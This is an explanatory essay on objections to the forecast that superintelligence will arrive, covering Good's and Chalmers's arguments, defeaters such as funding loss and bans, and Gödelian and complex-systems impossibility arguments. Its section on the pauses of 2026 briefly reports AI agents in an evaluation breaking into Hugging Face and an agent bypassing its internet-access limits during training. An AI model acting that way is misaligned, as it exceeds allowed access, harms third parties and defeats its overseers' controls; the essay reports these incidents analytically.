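# Objections to the prediction that superintelligence will arrive: intractability, loss of funding and other defeaters

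## The argument that superintelligence will arrive

Superintelligence is machine intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have predicted since at least the 1960s that it will arrive, usually with the condition that nothing prevents it. Critics have named many possible obstacles. Two of the most familiar are that the problem is too hard and that funding will run out before anyone solves it. How much either objection weakens the case depends on what proponents predict, and their predictions differ.

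### A machine that designs machines

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

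This reasoning starts once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and doesn't explain why anyone would build it. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

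The worry about funding is as old as the argument, since Good raised it himself. He reckoned that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a simulation of all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would raise it. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but that backers would probably offer no more than a thousandth of Keynes's value, about £100 million. Even that might be hard to get before the machine was built. He hoped that people working very closely with computers would achieve enough by 1980 or so to attract large grants.

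Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so he was wrong about the date, but this barely affects his reasoning about machines that design machines.

### Three premises and a condition

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence:

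- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, his other name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
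3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is, roughly, anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision to ban the research.

Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that produced far better science than any human would count as superintelligent even if it understood and felt nothing, and it would change the world just as much. This measure avoids many philosophical disputes about whether machines can really think.

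In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries, with perhaps one more century added. Chalmers chose these spans to be conservative, because other proponents had made much bolder predictions. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, predicted in 1996 that an intelligence explosion would come by 2021 (he no longer stands by that estimate). The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would exist by 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it somewhat better than even odds of arriving before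 2100.

Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's critics, objected that existing AI was still very far from human level. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this distance may cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but does little to undermine a forecast of centuries. Many later objections also apply mainly to the shorter forecasts. For example, showing that there will be no human-level AI by 2030 would refute Kurzweil's forecast but not Chalmers's.

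### What supports the premises

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour, and that a system that behaves like a human brain would count as AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. After reading his critics, Chalmers made the emulation argument his main one and the evolutionary argument secondary. He also estimated that it would take the rest of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another century to simulate whatever inner structure and overall architecture remained, and one more to simulate the body and its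 surroundings, though he admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants estimates.

Chalmers supports the second premise by appealing to what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation may have the same limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible. If one of them yields AI, a better program or learning algorithm should soon yield AI+. If brain emulation yields AI first, Chalmers expects the emulated brains to help find an extendible method.

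The third premise is Good's argument again, and here it needs a step that repeats. Call humanity AI₀, and call the first machine more intelligent than its makers AI₁. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to that of humans, so that δ is greater than 1. Chalmers now assumes a **proportionality thesis**: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as humans, then the best system it can design is at least δ times as intelligent as the best that humans can design. Humans can design AI₁. So AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and after n generations

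intelligence of AIₙ ≥ δⁿ × intelligence of AI₀.

Suppose that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, and that superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, a multiple that Chalmers uses for illustration. Then 49 generations are enough, since log 100 / log 1.1 is a little over 48. The thesis has to hold only over those generations. Chalmers adds that superintelligence should arrive soon after AI+, because AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains, so each step should take less time than the one humans took.

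The argument doesn't require "intelligence" to be one thing that anyone can measure, which some readers will doubt. It could use programming ability instead, as long as better programmers can build still better programmers and other abilities that people care about improve along with programming ability.

### How developers build capable AI now

Chalmers left open which route would lead to AI. In 2010 he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Developers have since put most of their effort into machine learning, one of the routes he listed.

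Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers. In training, the network predicts pieces of text or other data, and the training process compares each prediction with the real data and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can produce fluent text and working computer code. A further stage, post-training, refines it for particular tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, describes a growing focus on this stage. Good guessed much of this in 1965, when he expected a very large artificial neural net that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

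Progress along this route depends on a few inputs, and any of them could in principle give out.

**Computation.** Developers train larger networks on more data, which takes more arithmetic. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. They also use computation after training. Many systems now do better on hard questions by working on them for longer before answering, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread.

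**Algorithms.** Better training techniques reach the same capability with less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast this is happening. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold gain each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold one. Researchers often multiply the growth in computation by the gains from algorithms and call the result effective compute. If the estimates are sound and the gains do multiply, five times more computation and three times better algorithms each year would increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year.

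**Data.** The network can learn only from the data developers give it. Developers began with human writing and now add material generated by AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists generating this synthetic data, writing training code and designing hardware among the routine uses of AI in AI development. AI systems therefore do parts of the work of designing their successors, but Good's loop would need them to do all of it.

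**Money.** AI developers need money for chips, buildings, power and staff. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. About 70% of that went on computation, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, costs $38 billion before it opens.

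Extra funding has not always been able to increase computing power this much. In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, looked at a $94 million computer that the US government had ordered for its nuclear weapons programme. He concluded that even massive extra funding would add only modestly to computing power in the short term. By contrast, recent figures from Epoch AI show the cost of training growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by a factor of about 1.5. Together these imply that training computation grows a little over fivefold a year, which is close to the observed rate. The match is rough because the figures do not all cover the same years, but it suggests that developers have got most of their extra computation by spending more, and a smaller part from better chips.

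Chalmers's sense of "AI" is hard to apply to the systems this route has produced so far. heise online reports that early in 2026 the leading systems had improved most in fields such as mathematics and programming, yet still failed at tasks as simple as counting objects. An average human's abilities are much more even. One could therefore argue that the first premise has already come true for some abilities and remains a forecast for others.

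### Possible, eventual and soon

People who argue about superintelligence often run together three claims:

- **Superintelligence is possible.** Nothing in physics, or in the nature of intelligence, rules out a machine at the level of AI++.
- **Superintelligence will arrive eventually.** Someone, or some machine, will in fact build it, within a span that for Chalmers runs to centuries.
- **Superintelligence will arrive soon.** It will come within years, or at most a few decades.

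Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and each rests on different evidence. The emulation and evolutionary arguments bear mostly on possibility, and they support "eventually" only when combined with assumptions about how fast science and engineering advance. The case for "soon" relies on the trends in computation, algorithms and spending. Objections therefore differ in which claims they threaten. A proof that the brain does something no machine can copy would threaten all three, while a ten-year collapse in funding would defeat a forecast for 2035 but barely affect one for 2300.

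A time frame of centuries makes the prediction hard to test, because almost nothing that could happen in a decade would count against it. Chalmers concedes that AI has a history of failed optimistic predictions, that many of them were not obviously unreasonable when people made them, and that their failure should significantly change one's beliefs. He still thinks that the balance of considerations distinctly favours AI in the end.

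Chalmers also makes his conclusion conditional, claiming that superintelligence will arrive within centuries *absent defeaters*. Anyone who wants to drop that condition has to argue separately that no defeater will occur, or that none will last long enough to matter. Chalmers accepts that proponents carry this burden, and in return he asks opponents to say where they think the argument fails.

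## What counts as a defeater

Chalmers's prediction would be empty if "absent defeaters" covered too much. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made this complaint on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), after hearing Chalmers present an early version of the argument in New York. By Pigliucci's account, when asked what a defeater was, Chalmers replied that it was pretty much anything that humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Without a classification of defeaters, Pigliucci wrote, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". He also complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he gave no positive reasons for his premises, leaving sceptics to disprove them.

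Chalmers dealt with most of this in a paper he published the following year, where he defined the three levels, argued for each premise, and limited defeaters to things that keep intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He stressed that this is narrower than "anything that would prevent superintelligence". On the broader definition, he would be claiming only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is close to trivial.

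On the narrow definition, a defeater can only stop people from using a capacity they have. If nobody has the capacity, the argument fails because one of its premises is false, and no defeater is involved. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. "Absent defeaters" therefore means roughly "given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances". The rest of the argument claims that humans will have the capacity to build AI within centuries, and that each stage will then be able to build the next. A sceptic can dispute that claim, so it isn't trivial. Pigliucci's complaint is still partly right, because "reasonably favourable" is vague.

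### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion needs three things. There has to be a capacity that amplifies itself, as programming ability might. Other capacities that people care about have to grow along with it. And the systems that have these capacities have to use them. Each requirement could fail:

- **Structural obstacles.** No capacity amplifies itself for long enough. Human intelligence might already be near an upper limit, humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation.
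- **Correlation obstacles.** One capacity grows without bringing the others with it. Machines might become ever better at writing programs but no better at solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** The capacities exist but nobody uses them, because of a defeater.

Chalmers has no conclusive argument against any of these obstacles. On structural obstacles, he says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence. On correlation obstacles, he replies that a machine's ability to design systems may correlate only weakly with its own scientific ability, but should correlate better with its ability to design systems that are good at science. A machine that was a superb programmer but a poor scientist could still build a good scientist. This reply helps only if the machine can tell what makes a good scientist,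 and Chalmers leaves open how strong the correlations are.

He considers manifestation obstacles the most serious and divides them into two kinds. **Situational defeaters** are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and resource shortages. **Motivational defeaters** are a lack of will to build more intelligent systems, or active prevention by people who don't want them built. Either kind could arise before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. An AI+ might decline to create a successor, either because its designers built it to decline or because it concluded that a successor was not in its interests.

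### "Too hard" and "too expensive"

Someone who says the problem is too hard denies one of Chalmers's three premises. If humans cannot build human-level AI within centuries, the first premise is false. If they can build it but neither they nor their machines can get much further, the second or third is false. But someone who says the money will run out can accept all three, because a lack of money would only keep people from using their capacity to build superintelligence. Such an unfavourable circumstance is a situational defeater, and Chalmers's conclusion already makes an exception for those.

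Chalmers doubts that a lack of resources will stop progress. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of a resource such as energy, and that the same could happen here. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks AI+ systems would probably find new ways to exploit energy. He says, without elaborating, that something similar applies to money. This is more reassuring about the later stages than about the first, because humans have to fund the creation of AI+ without its help.

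The line between the two objections is not sharp. In a footnote, Chalmers admits that it is hard to distinguish circumstances that stop people from using a capacity from those in which they never had it, and that resource limits could be either. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes. He is right if the only question is whether superintelligence will arrive, since it fails to arrive either way, but the distinction affects whether the argument is sound. If a shortage of money is a defeater, the argument can be sound even though its condition that there be no defeaters is not met, but if the shortage means that nobody has the capacity, a premise is false. A rough test is whether people would have had the missing resources if things had gone reasonably well.

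### Prevention and delay

Chalmers's definition does not mention how long a defeater lasts, and this makes a large difference to what it does to a forecast.

A nuclear war is a clear situational defeater. It would prevent superintelligence if it killed everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to make computers. A war that set industry back by fifty years would probably only delay superintelligence, and a forecast of "within centuries" could still come true.

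A **ten-year collapse in funding** is also situational. People would still have most of their knowledge, and the collapse wouldn't make the problem harder. The collapse would therefore only delay superintelligence, which matters to a forecast measured in years but hardly to one measured in centuries.

A **permanent ban** is a motivational defeater that prevents superintelligence for as long as it holds. No generation can guarantee that the next will keep the ban, so it is permanent only if every later generation renews and enforces it. Predicting a permanent ban therefore means forecasting politics over centuries.

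The hardest case is a cost of a thousand times the world's current annual output. No ordinary run of good luck would give a developer that much money, so by the rough test the developer lacks the capacity, and "too expensive" has become a version of "too hard". But economic growth could bring the cost within reach. Suppose the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year and people spend 1 per cent of output on the project. They would cover the cost in about 270 years, which is still "within centuries". With no growth, they would need 100,000 years. The same cost could therefore delay the project or, for practical purposes, prevent it, depending on an assumption about the economy that has nothing to do with AI. The wait would be shorter if the technology also became cheaper.

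### Reasons and events

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and evidence, use "defeater" in another sense. For John Pollock, a defeater is a reason to give up a conclusion that would otherwise be justified. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the support for the conclusion is no good, even if the conclusion is true. Suppose a wall looks red. A reliable witness's statement that the wall is white is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall is an undercutting defeater, because even a white wall would look red under that lamp.

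Pollock's defeaters are reasons, while Chalmers's are things that happen in the world. An asteroid that nobody has noticed could be a defeater in Chalmers's sense without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. The two kinds also bear on different claims. Good evidence that a devastating war is coming would rebut the unconditional prediction that superintelligence will arrive, but not the claim that it will arrive absent defeaters. Evidence that more intelligent designers do not build proportionately more intelligent systems would undercut the case for Chalmers's third premise, though superintelligence might still arrive by another route.

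In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) argued that a catastrophe is predictable. He drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that advanced civilisations may run so many simulations of beings like us that most such beings are simulated. Prinz reasoned that if an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings whose creators are superintelligent. Those creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. He also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might kill us first.

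Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument but thought Prinz's use of it was flawed. He expected that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended, and collect the statistics at the end. He thought simulated beings would endanger mainly creators who were watching them, so the creators of an unwatched simulation would have little reason to shut it down. On more ordinary disasters, he said "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content with his conditional conclusion. This is a fair defence of the argument as he stated it, but it means Prinz could be right about the catastrophe without refuting Chalmers.

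### Technical and cultural plateaus

A more recent classification comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and two of their four answers are that AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a **technical plateau**, the science is too difficult and scientific barriers stop progress. In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the research. (In their other two answers extremely powerful AI does arrive, but it either has no goals that lead it to destroy humanity or remains under effective human oversight.)

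A technical plateau looks much like Chalmers's structural obstacles, and a cultural plateau looks like one of his motivational defeaters. The match is imperfect because Cappelen and colleagues count AI as extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival, and they think millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons might do so. A barrier just above human level would therefore prevent superintelligence without counting as a technical plateau.

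A loss of funding fits neither definition well. If investors withdrew from AI, nobody would have banned anything or shown that the science was too difficult. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues say that progress hampered by a lack of money could count as either kind of plateau, because science depends on investment, talent and norms as well as on facts about algorithms. They leave the choice to the reader.

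How to classify a loss of funding probably depends on why the money went. A recession that dried up investment would be an unfavourable circumstance. Backers who had the money but no longer wanted anyone to build such systems would be a motivational defeater. If backers left because rising spending was producing less and less progress, the lack of money would be a symptom of a structural obstacle. This third possibility is the most awkward for proponents, because new money would not fix it. A plateau, as Cappelen and colleagues use the term, also has to last for thousands of years, and it is hard to imagine a shortage of money lasting that long unless something else sustains it.

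Responding to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung objected that its list of survival stories may be incomplete. In their *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle. They consider the taxonomy one useful way to divide up the possibilities, not the only correct one, but they doubt that it leaves out much. Kate Vredenburgh, another respondent, argued that even a technical plateau would not make humanity safe, because weaker AI systems spread throughout society could slowly make its institutions fragile, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. Her argument is about danger, not about whether superintelligence will arrive, but it shows that predicting AI will stop improving is different from predicting it will stop mattering.

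### Whether a ban could last

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may no longer want AI or AI+ as it gets closer, and governments might use legal, financial or military means to stop it. He says it is not obvious that such prevention could succeed indefinitely, mainly because of competition. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

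Cappelen and colleagues give a fuller version of this argument. Whoever builds powerful AI stands to gain enormously, while everyone shares the risk, so each developer has an incentive to continue even if they all agree that the technology is too dangerous. If one developer stops, its rivals still create the risk. A ban that covers only some countries has the same weakness, because countries without a ban would expect faster economic growth.

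A ban also has to hold every year, because a single successful breakaway project may be enough to defeat it. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have roughly a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three. If the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, its chance of lasting three centuries would be about 74 per cent. The argument from competition therefore depends on how reliable enforcement can be. Cappelen and colleagues point out that large AI models need special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make, so governments might be able to help enforce a ban by monitoring the chips. Competition would also weaken if leaders came to believe that the winner of the race would probably die along with everyone else.

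The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using a machine for enforcement. His "AI Nanny" would be an AI+ system that watched for attempts to build further AI+ and blocked them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so somebody would build a system more intelligent than the nanny before it was ready. He thought an enormous worldwide project might avoid this, but doubted that countries could coordinate one.

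It is also unclear what would persuade people to impose a ban. The precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm, seems to favour one. Vredenburgh argues that it may not, because each new system adds only a little risk while offering large benefits, so the principle never forbids the next step even when it would forbid all the steps together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each step also makes later steps more likely, which a far-sighted decision-maker would count against it. They add that the accumulated risk must cross the principle's threshold at some point, but concede that it may be hard in practice to tell when that has happened.

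They place more hope in accidents, but they think an accident would produce a ban only if it were large, clearly caused by AI, and without an easy fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents at nuclear power stations made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal, and none of the precedents has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

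Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and its Discontents*, suggest that mass unemployment, like an accident, could lead to a ban, because unrest over rapid automation could build political support for one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such unrest has usually led to delays, not permanent bans. The Luddites, for example, failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. One exception is New Jersey's old law against drivers pumping their own petrol, which is still in force. But discontented workers in one country have little influence on policy in another, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder it becomes to give it up.

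### The pauses of 2026

In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an interviewer that industries will make sacrifices in an emergency, but that AI did not yet present one. In one accident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

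OpenAI went further in September, after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

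These pauses are some evidence for Chalmers's view that motivation is the likeliest defeater. Companies with a great deal to gain stopped work voluntarily, and at some cost. But the pauses fell far short of a ban. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it was treating the accidents as fixable. Cappelen and colleagues expect this response to keep most accidents from leading to a ban. Not all of OpenAI's rivals waited, either. Google unveiled a new leading model within days of OpenAI's September announcement, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

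In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A coordinated slowdown with outside enforcement would better test whether motivation can hold back AI for long, since the pauses so far have lasted weeks and each company could end its own at any time.

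## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or intractable

Some critics of AI think superintelligence will not arrive even if nobody bans it and funding continues. They claim that building human-level AI is impossible or would take an unrealistic amount of time. If they are right, Chalmers's first premise is false.

People who call human-level AI impossible may mean any of three things:

- **No machine can do it.** Human intelligence depends on something that no artificial device could have.
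- **No computer can do it.** Some artificial device might match human intelligence, but not one that works by running a program.
- **No feasible learning process can find it.** A suitable program exists, but finding it by training on data would take more time or data than anyone will have.

If no machine can have human-level intelligence, then no computer can, and there is no program for a learning process to find. The reverse does not hold, because even if learning is infeasible, engineers might still be able to write the program by hand or copy it from a brain.

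Philosophers still debate whether human-level AI is possible. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) discusses arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, is impossible because of the nature of intelligence. But several of the best-known arguments support only the claim that AGI is impossible on computers, even when their proponents talk about machines in general.

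### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. G amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence", which is true because F cannot prove it.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961):

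1. Any machine that someone proposes as a model of the human mind corresponds to some formal system F, and the machine can assert only what F can prove.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician who examines F can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mathematician's mind.

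Critics most often reject step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can normally prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F is complicated enough to model a whole human mind, the mathematician may have no way of finding out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument.

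The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human mathematical reasoning is not algorithmic. He claimed that mathematicians can see that their own methods of proof are sound. If those methods amounted to an algorithm that mathematicians knew to be sound, they could see that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not establish. He concluded that they are not using an algorithm that they know to be sound. This leaves open that they use one whose soundness they cannot recognise, or one that is slightly unsound, but Penrose found both ideas implausible. Chalmers objected in a 1995 paper to the assumption that people can know their own reasoning to be sound, which he thought led to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a computer. He repeated in his reply to critics that Gödelian arguments fail.

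Neither Lucas nor Penrose ruled out every kind of artificial intelligence. Lucas wrote that a machine too complicated for his argument to apply to would no longer count as a machine in his sense, and that its maker would have created a mind. Penrose thought that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity to describe it. His argument would not apply to a device that used the same process.

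It is also unclear how much seeing the truth of Gödel sentences has to do with intelligence. Step 1 treats the machine as asserting only what it can prove, but scientists guess, test their guesses and are often wrong, and an AI system can do the same. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classes Gödel's theorem among limits on deduction, which it describes as limits on reaching perfect certainty. The paper collects dozens of impossibility results but assumes from the start that intelligent, goal-achieving behaviour is computable.

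### Computational classes

The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued directly against Chalmers. He sorted systems by what they could compute in principle. Systems at level M2 can compute whatever a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory) can. Systems at level M3 can also solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop running.

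Bringsjord's main argument is that AI will never reach AI++ because it starts at M2 and no M2 system can create an M3 system. He also argues that AI will not even reach human level, because humans are already at M3 while AI is confined to M2.

Chalmers made several replies. First, intelligence differs from computational class. If humans are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class, so it could have plenty of room for AI++. Second, the theory of computation shows only that an M2 system cannot produce an M3 system from its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An M2 system that could manipulate physical materials might assemble a device that exploited noncomputational processes in nature. Third, apart from Gödelian arguments, there is little reason to think that humans are at M3.

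Chalmers's fourth reply is the most general. If humans *are* at M3, and humans are part of nature, then nature must contain noncomputational processes that support intelligence, and engineers could in principle use those processes too. This answers Penrose as well as Bringsjord, because the "AI" in Chalmers's first premise is an artificial system with a certain level of ability and need not be a classical computer. But nobody knows how to build a noncomputational thinking machine. If one were necessary, the companies now training neural networks would be using the wrong approach, and forecasts of superintelligence within a decade or two would seem much less plausible than forecasts of it within centuries.

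### Rules and know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The leading programs of the time stored facts as explicit statements and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus argued roughly as follows:

1. These programs can match human intelligence only if explicit facts and rules can capture what intelligent people know.
2. Much of what people know is know-how, such as a sense of which facts matter in a conversation. Nobody can reduce it to rules, because people need judgement to apply a rule, and if they needed further rules for that, they would need judgement to apply those too.
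3. So these programs cannot match human intelligence.

This was a good diagnosis of what was wrong with rule-based programs, but most critics object to extending it to all computers. Alan Turing had discussed a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as the fact that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Similarly, a neural network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but no programmer has written any rule about what matters in a conversation.

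Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided his original argument. In the 1992 edition of his book he raised a different worry, that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared much of their bodies, needs and culture. Three of Chalmers's critics later raised related concerns. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can supply them, either by giving the system a robot body and intelligent company or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. This is probably enough to defend the claim that AI is possible, though Chalmers admitted that it might take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

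### Complex systems

A more recent argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out their reasoning as a series of premises. In brief:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
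2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. The human brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
4. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a superintelligent one.

Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons for step 3. Complex systems are *non-ergodic*, so modelling them by averaging over space and time loses information. They are also *non-Markovian*, meaning their behaviour depends on more of their history than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith treat language as a prime example. They think that mastering language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that a machine cannot learn to do it because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

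Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objected most strongly to step 3. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of mathematical model, but to prove impossibility they would also have to show that no other type could exist, and they do not. The complex-systems specialists they cite wrote that such systems are algorithmic and that people who call them incomprehensible are wrong.

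He also rejected step 1. Emulating a person's thinking means reproducing the process behind it in detail, but a simulation can use a different process as long as it produces the same results. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and an AI system would only need to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport pointed out that human drivers don't have it either.

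Step 1 has since become harder to defend, because networks trained on human text now produce fluent language without emulating anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could say that fluency is not mastery, since these systems still make strange mistakes. But they would then need a test of mastery that people pass and no future system could pass.

### When "possible in principle" is not enough

A problem can be solvable in principle but take too many steps to solve in practice. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, usually written n. If the number of steps grows like n² or some other fixed power of n, the problem can be solved in *polynomial time*, and computer scientists call it tractable. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve as n increases. When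 n is 50, n² is 2,500 but 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

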